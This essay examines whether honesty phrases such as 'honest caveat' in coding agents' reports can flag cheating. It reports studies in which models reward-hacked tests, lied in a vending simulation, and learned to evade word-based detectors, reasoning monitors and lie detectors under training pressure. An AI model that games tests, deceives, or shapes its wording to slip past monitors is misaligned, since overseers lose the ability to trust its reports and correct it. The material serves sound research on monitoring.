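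The use of honesty words can change much faster than that. In an October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. The total number of tells fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548, because Opus 5.5 had new ones. For example, it used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. These figures come from articles, and the phrases may have changed by different amounts in coding agents' reports.

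A decline of that size would make a flag nearly useless without lowering its precision. Suppose again that "honest caveat" appears in 10% of honest reports and 16% of reports from violations, and that a search of 10,000 runs flags 1,012, of which 32 are violations. If both rates fell by a factor of 26, the same search would flag about 39 runs, of which one would be a violation. Precision would still be about 3%, so reviewers who tracked only precision wouldn't notice that the search was finding far fewer violations.

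Phrases that annoy users may be especially short-lived. Jadhav describes a cycle in which users complain about a phrase and then find that a new model has replaced it with another. Such phrases can also appear abruptly. One user counted 0.5 uses of "load-bearing" per 10,000 words from Opus 4.6 and 12 per 10,000 from Opus 4.7. Jadhav considers one person's count thin evidence for the exact ratio but thinks the complaints are consistent enough to confirm a jump. Honesty assertions became candidates for a flag because users disliked them, which also gives Anthropic a reason to remove them.

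### Instructions against "honestly"

Anthropic has already tried to suppress some honesty assertions through the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before each conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that the company told Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The instruction is absent from the April prompt for Opus 4.7 and the prompt for Fable 5, but it appears in the prompt for the next model, Fable 5.1. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude is honest by default and that such words "come off as disingenuous". *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) describes the instruction as a "hot fix", or quick repair.

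A marker's frequency can therefore change when someone edits a prompt, even if the model stays the same, and it can differ between products that use the same model. The published prompts cover Claude's website and mobile apps, but not the API that companies use to build their own agents. Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code. A baseline rate measured in the Claude app could be wrong for a coding agent.

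The instruction would also affect some entries on a marker list more than others. It names "honestly" but not "honest caveat", the phrase that programmers complained about, so Claude could follow it and still write "honest caveat". There appears to be no published measurement of how much the instruction reduced the use of any of these words. Users' attempts to ban "load-bearing" give some reason to doubt that such instructions work. According to Jadhav, people were still reporting the word from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 even as they added more rules against it to their instruction files.

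### How a rewarded word spreads

The best-documented case of a word spreading through training is "goblin". *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it.

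OpenAI compared outputs for the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins to find the cause. The reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs that mentioned them in 76.2% of the datasets examined. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to responses with it. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself because it used some of the models' outputs as training examples for later models. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

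A reward for admitting uncertainty could have spread "honest caveat" in the same way. The phrase's frequency would then depend on an old reward rather than on what the agent had done. Only the company that trained the model could confirm this. It could repeat OpenAI's comparison with pairs of reports on the same conduct, one with the phrase and one without, and check which got the higher reward.

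### Rewarding the sound of honesty

Companies want their models to be honest, but whoever scores a report may find honest wording easier to recognize than honest work. One hypothesis is that Claude learned the vocabulary of honesty, without the corresponding conduct, from training on its constitution, the long document in which Anthropic describes how the model should think and behave. The constitution uses "honesty" and "genuinely" much more often than ordinary English does. A stronger version of the hypothesis holds that Claude's conduct became worse. The evidence offered for this is Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending business in which newer Claude models lied about competitors' prices and exclusive supply deals.

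This hypothesis faces several objections. Anthropic was expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at the same time, and a more capable model trained to pursue goals might lie to win a business game whatever document it had learned from. Models often pick up verbal habits with no special cause. An earlier Claude that already had this habit may have helped write the constitution, in which case the model would have influenced the document. The timing is also uncertain, because Anthropic has used constitutions of some kind for years, and outsiders don't know exactly which version each model learned from.

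Because of these objections, the hypothesis remains a guess. A company could test it by training two copies of a model, one on the constitution and one on a text that states the same principles in different words. If the first copy used more honesty assertions but committed as many verified violations as the second, the constitution's wording would have affected the model's vocabulary but not its conduct. If the first copy also committed more violations, the result would support the stronger version of the hypothesis.

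A phrase can become much rarer without a comparable change in cheating. In the coding experiments by Ozer and colleagues and by Ozer and Nti, Opus 5 cheated in one of 60 runs and Opus 5.5 in none of 120, yet "is genuinely" was 26 times rarer in Opus 5.5's articles than in Opus 5's. Cheating had almost no room to fall, so the comparison doesn't prove that the phrase and the conduct are unrelated. But the phrase's decline would have wrongly suggested a large improvement in conduct.

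A model could also make fewer honesty assertions while becoming less honest. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed system-prompt instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, whose prompt discourages the words "honestly" and "genuinely". People using the Claude app could therefore see fewer honesty assertions from a model that was less reliable in this respect.

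### Why dropping the word is cheaper than dropping the violation

A company that has a flag for cheating may be tempted to use it in training. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for coding agents, the model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to behave as it did in the higher-scoring ones. Penalizing the phrase "honest caveat" lowers the score of every report that contains it. But most reports from violations don't contain the phrase, so training can favour those reports and leave the cheating unchanged.

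The rewards in one of Wong and colleagues' experiments show how large the difference is. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. Cheating earned the full 3.5 points, while honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, averaging 1.55 points. Suppose each flagged run loses 3 points, and "honest caveat" appears in 16% of cheating runs and 10% of honest ones. The last column shows the effect of a monitor that is right 90% of the time and errs at random.

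| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty on the phrase | Penalty from the 90% accurate monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, same wording as before | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Cheats, never uses the phrase | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Attempts the task honestly, same wording as before | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With the penalty on the phrase, cheating still earns more than twice as much reward as honest work, and cheating without the phrase earns the most. Honest work earns more than cheating under the accurate monitor, and changing the wording doesn't increase the reward.

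Companies often add a second penalty, called KL regularization, for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model stops doing something that it used to do in a share p of its runs, and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is

D = −ln(1 − p)

This measure is 0.17 for dropping a phrase that appears in 16% of reports. For a model that cheats in 86% of its runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Ozer and Nti's experiment, it is 1.97 for giving up cheating, more than eleven times as large. Regularization would therefore further favor dropping the phrase over giving up cheating. For a model that cheats in only 5% of runs, giving up cheating would measure 0.05, so regularization would favor that over dropping the phrase, although the model would still lose the points it gained by cheating.

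### What happened when researchers trained against detectors

The most direct evidence about word-based detectors comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts. The model earned a reward when its solution passed the visible tests, minus a penalty that depended on a detector's score. One of the detectors was the word-count classifier that had separated shortcuts from other runs with an AUROC of 0.95.

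This classifier failed when it was used as a penalty in training. Within 240 training steps, its AUROC on the model's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than shortcuts. It scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5, and cheating returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. A detector that read the model's activations and was not used in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

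The classifier counted words in code and test files, whereas a flag for honesty assertions would use the final report. The report is probably even easier to change than code, because it doesn't have to run or pass any tests. The result seems to have depended on the kind of feature the detector used. When Jiang and colleagues penalized the model with a detector that also used the structure of the code, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.98 after 240 steps, and only 1.2% of passing solutions contained cheating.

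Judge models can also fail in training, even if they interpret the text correctly. A 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, begins by showing how useful an agent's reasoning can be to a judge. While OpenAI was training a frontier model, a judge that read both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of instances of two common hacks, compared with 60% for a judge that read only the actions.

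Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model with a penalty from a judge that read only its reasoning. At first, the model solved more tasks properly than one trained without the penalty and cheated no more often. With further training, the judge's recall fell to near zero while the model continued to cheat at a significant rate, though less than the model trained without the penalty. The researchers could detect this cheating only with a separate test, which restored the original test files and ran the final code against them.

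Other experiments have produced both honest and evasive models. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe as a lie detector when labeling examples for training. In their scheme, an undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Some of the resulting models were mostly honest, while others lied in over 85% of their answers. Wong and colleagues report that Taufeeque and colleagues also found both honesty and evasion in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026).

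Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three settings where it learned to exploit a flaw without being encouraged to. In the coding setting, the model still ended up reward hacking in most runs when simple penalties from a probe or a judge were added. In three training runs that were also checked with other judges, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a detector out of training therefore doesn't fully protect it if a company trains against a similar one.

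### Conditions that kept detection working

Each row of the table compares settings within the same study, so mainly one condition differs. The figures from Jiang and colleagues are the share of passing solutions that contained cheating, and those from Cundy and Gleave are the share of answers that were lies.

| Condition | Where detection failed | Where it held |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight, relative to the reward for passing (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% at 0.5 | 3% at 10 |
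| Detector's recall (Cundy and Gleave) | 93% at a recall of 57% | 8% at a recall of 95% |
| Training method (Cundy and Gleave) | Over 85% when the model learned from its own attempts and recall was below about 70% | Under 25% when it learned from fixed examples |
| KL regularization, with a recall of about 70% (Cundy and Gleave) | About 90% when weak | Close to zero when strong |

The penalty for detected cheating has to exceed the reward for passing the tests. At a weight of 0.5, a detected shortcut that passed the tests still earned 0.5, while an honest attempt that failed earned nothing. At weights of 2 and 10, the activation detector reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. It also raised honest passes from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the model was still solving problems.

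High recall matters for a similar reason. Under Cundy and Gleave's scoring, a lie earns 2 − 3r points on average if the detector has a recall of r, while a truthful answer earns 1. Lying therefore earns less than telling the truth once r exceeds one third, so a detector with random errors should need only modest recall. In the experiment, models that learned from their own attempts became overwhelmingly deceptive when recall was below about 70%. The gap suggests that the models learned to tell the particular lies that the detector missed. The calculation is rough because the models were trained on a second model's predictions of these rewards.

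Wong and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. More capable judges also lost less accuracy during training, even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. A detector's accuracy on existing transcripts is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once it is used to train a model.

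Wong and colleagues warn that strong penalties can also encourage evasion, which seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' success at high penalty weights. One likely reason is that the detectors were trained on different data. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of shortcuts by the same model in the same kind of task, while Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on related datasets, not on hacks from the coding setting. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on hacks from that setting. When they used it in repeats of the training runs that had supplied its examples, none of those runs ended in reward hacking. In new runs the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores became less reliable.

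Removing flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them also helped. This kept the probe's scores from drifting, although some models still learned to cheat, and it didn't help with judges. Using easier problems reduced reward hacking too. Without any monitor, the model ended up reward hacking in 60% of training runs on the easiest problems and in all runs on the hardest. Wong and colleagues combined several such changes and reduced reward hacking in medical conversations by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. The same approach with a probe reduced it by only 9 points in biography writing.

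A count of honesty assertions meets none of the main conditions. The hypothetical markers with a d of 0.2 and 0.55 had a recall of 14% and 23%, below the one third needed under Cundy and Gleave's points if errors were random. The errors also wouldn't be random, because they depend on wording the model can change very easily. A stronger penalty would mainly increase the reward for dropping these assertions.

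### Rewriting without any training

Detectors based on wording can fail even when nobody changes the model. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish true from invented personal stories. They then asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite a story without altering its meaning so that the classifier would change its label. The writers had up to ten attempts and could see the classifier's score after each one. The classifier had originally labelled all of these stories correctly and with confidence.

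| | Before rewriting | After people's rewrites | After Llama 3.3's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's AUROC | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Lies that became "true" | | 53% | 91% |
| Truths that became "lies" | | 52% | 4% |

People were about equally good at making lies read as true and making true stories read as lies, but the language model was much better at the first. It needed about 2.4 attempts on average to get its best result with lies, compared with 4.2 for people. Disguising lies matters more for a flag on agents' reports, because the flag is meant to catch false reports. However, the stories were human memories and inventions, not agents' reports about their own work.

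The result for Llama 3.3 also shows why AUROC alone isn't enough to monitor a flag. After the model's rewrites, the classifier caught only 9% of lies at the original threshold, but its AUROC of 0.77 means that it still tended to rank lies as more suspicious than truths. A lower threshold would catch more lies but also raise more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave likewise found that, in a model that had learned to lie undetected, many lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the word-count classifier in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, because its ranking had reversed.

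### Maintaining a marker

The first precaution is to keep the marker out of training. A company should not reward or penalize the phrase, use it to select training examples, or tell the agent to avoid it. Less direct uses also carry some risk. While training a frontier model, OpenAI used runs flagged by its judge to decide which training tasks to repair. Baker and colleagues note that this could gradually favour hacks the judge misses, though they had found no evidence that it did.

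Outside users have no control over a company's training and often don't know what it rewards. They should assume that any release may have changed the marker, and test it again each time with violations established from code or logs. The same applies to known changes in the system prompt. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before using the flag, record the word list, matching rules, threshold and conditions for retirement. Anyone who writes these conditions after seeing disappointing results will be tempted to excuse them.
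2. For each new version, collect 1,000 reports from ordinary tasks that offer no reason to cheat. If the phrase appears in 10% of them, this estimates its usual rate to within about two percentage points. If only the usual rate has changed, reset the threshold.
3. Run the same set of test tasks on each version until there are about 400 violations and 400 honest runs, matched by task and prompt. Calculate the AUROC and keep using the flag only if the result is above 0.54, which a useless marker would exceed by chance about 2.5% of the time.
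4. Suspend the flag after one failed test and retire it after two in a row. A marker with a true d of 0.2 would fail a single test about 21% of the time, but two in a row less than 5% of the time.
5. Retire the flag at once if the company is known to have trained against it. Do the same if the AUROC is clearly below 0.5, and don't simply reverse the flag, because the direction may change again.

Some models will not produce enough violations for the third step. Repeating Ozer and Nti's tasks with Opus 5.5, for example, would probably not yield 400 cases. The flag should stay suspended for such a model, since a good result on an older version is weak evidence that the flag works on the new one.

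Reviewers who drop a phrase will probably try several of the new model's habits as replacements, and a useless one could pass the third step by chance. Any replacement should therefore pass again on runs the reviewers did not use to choose it.
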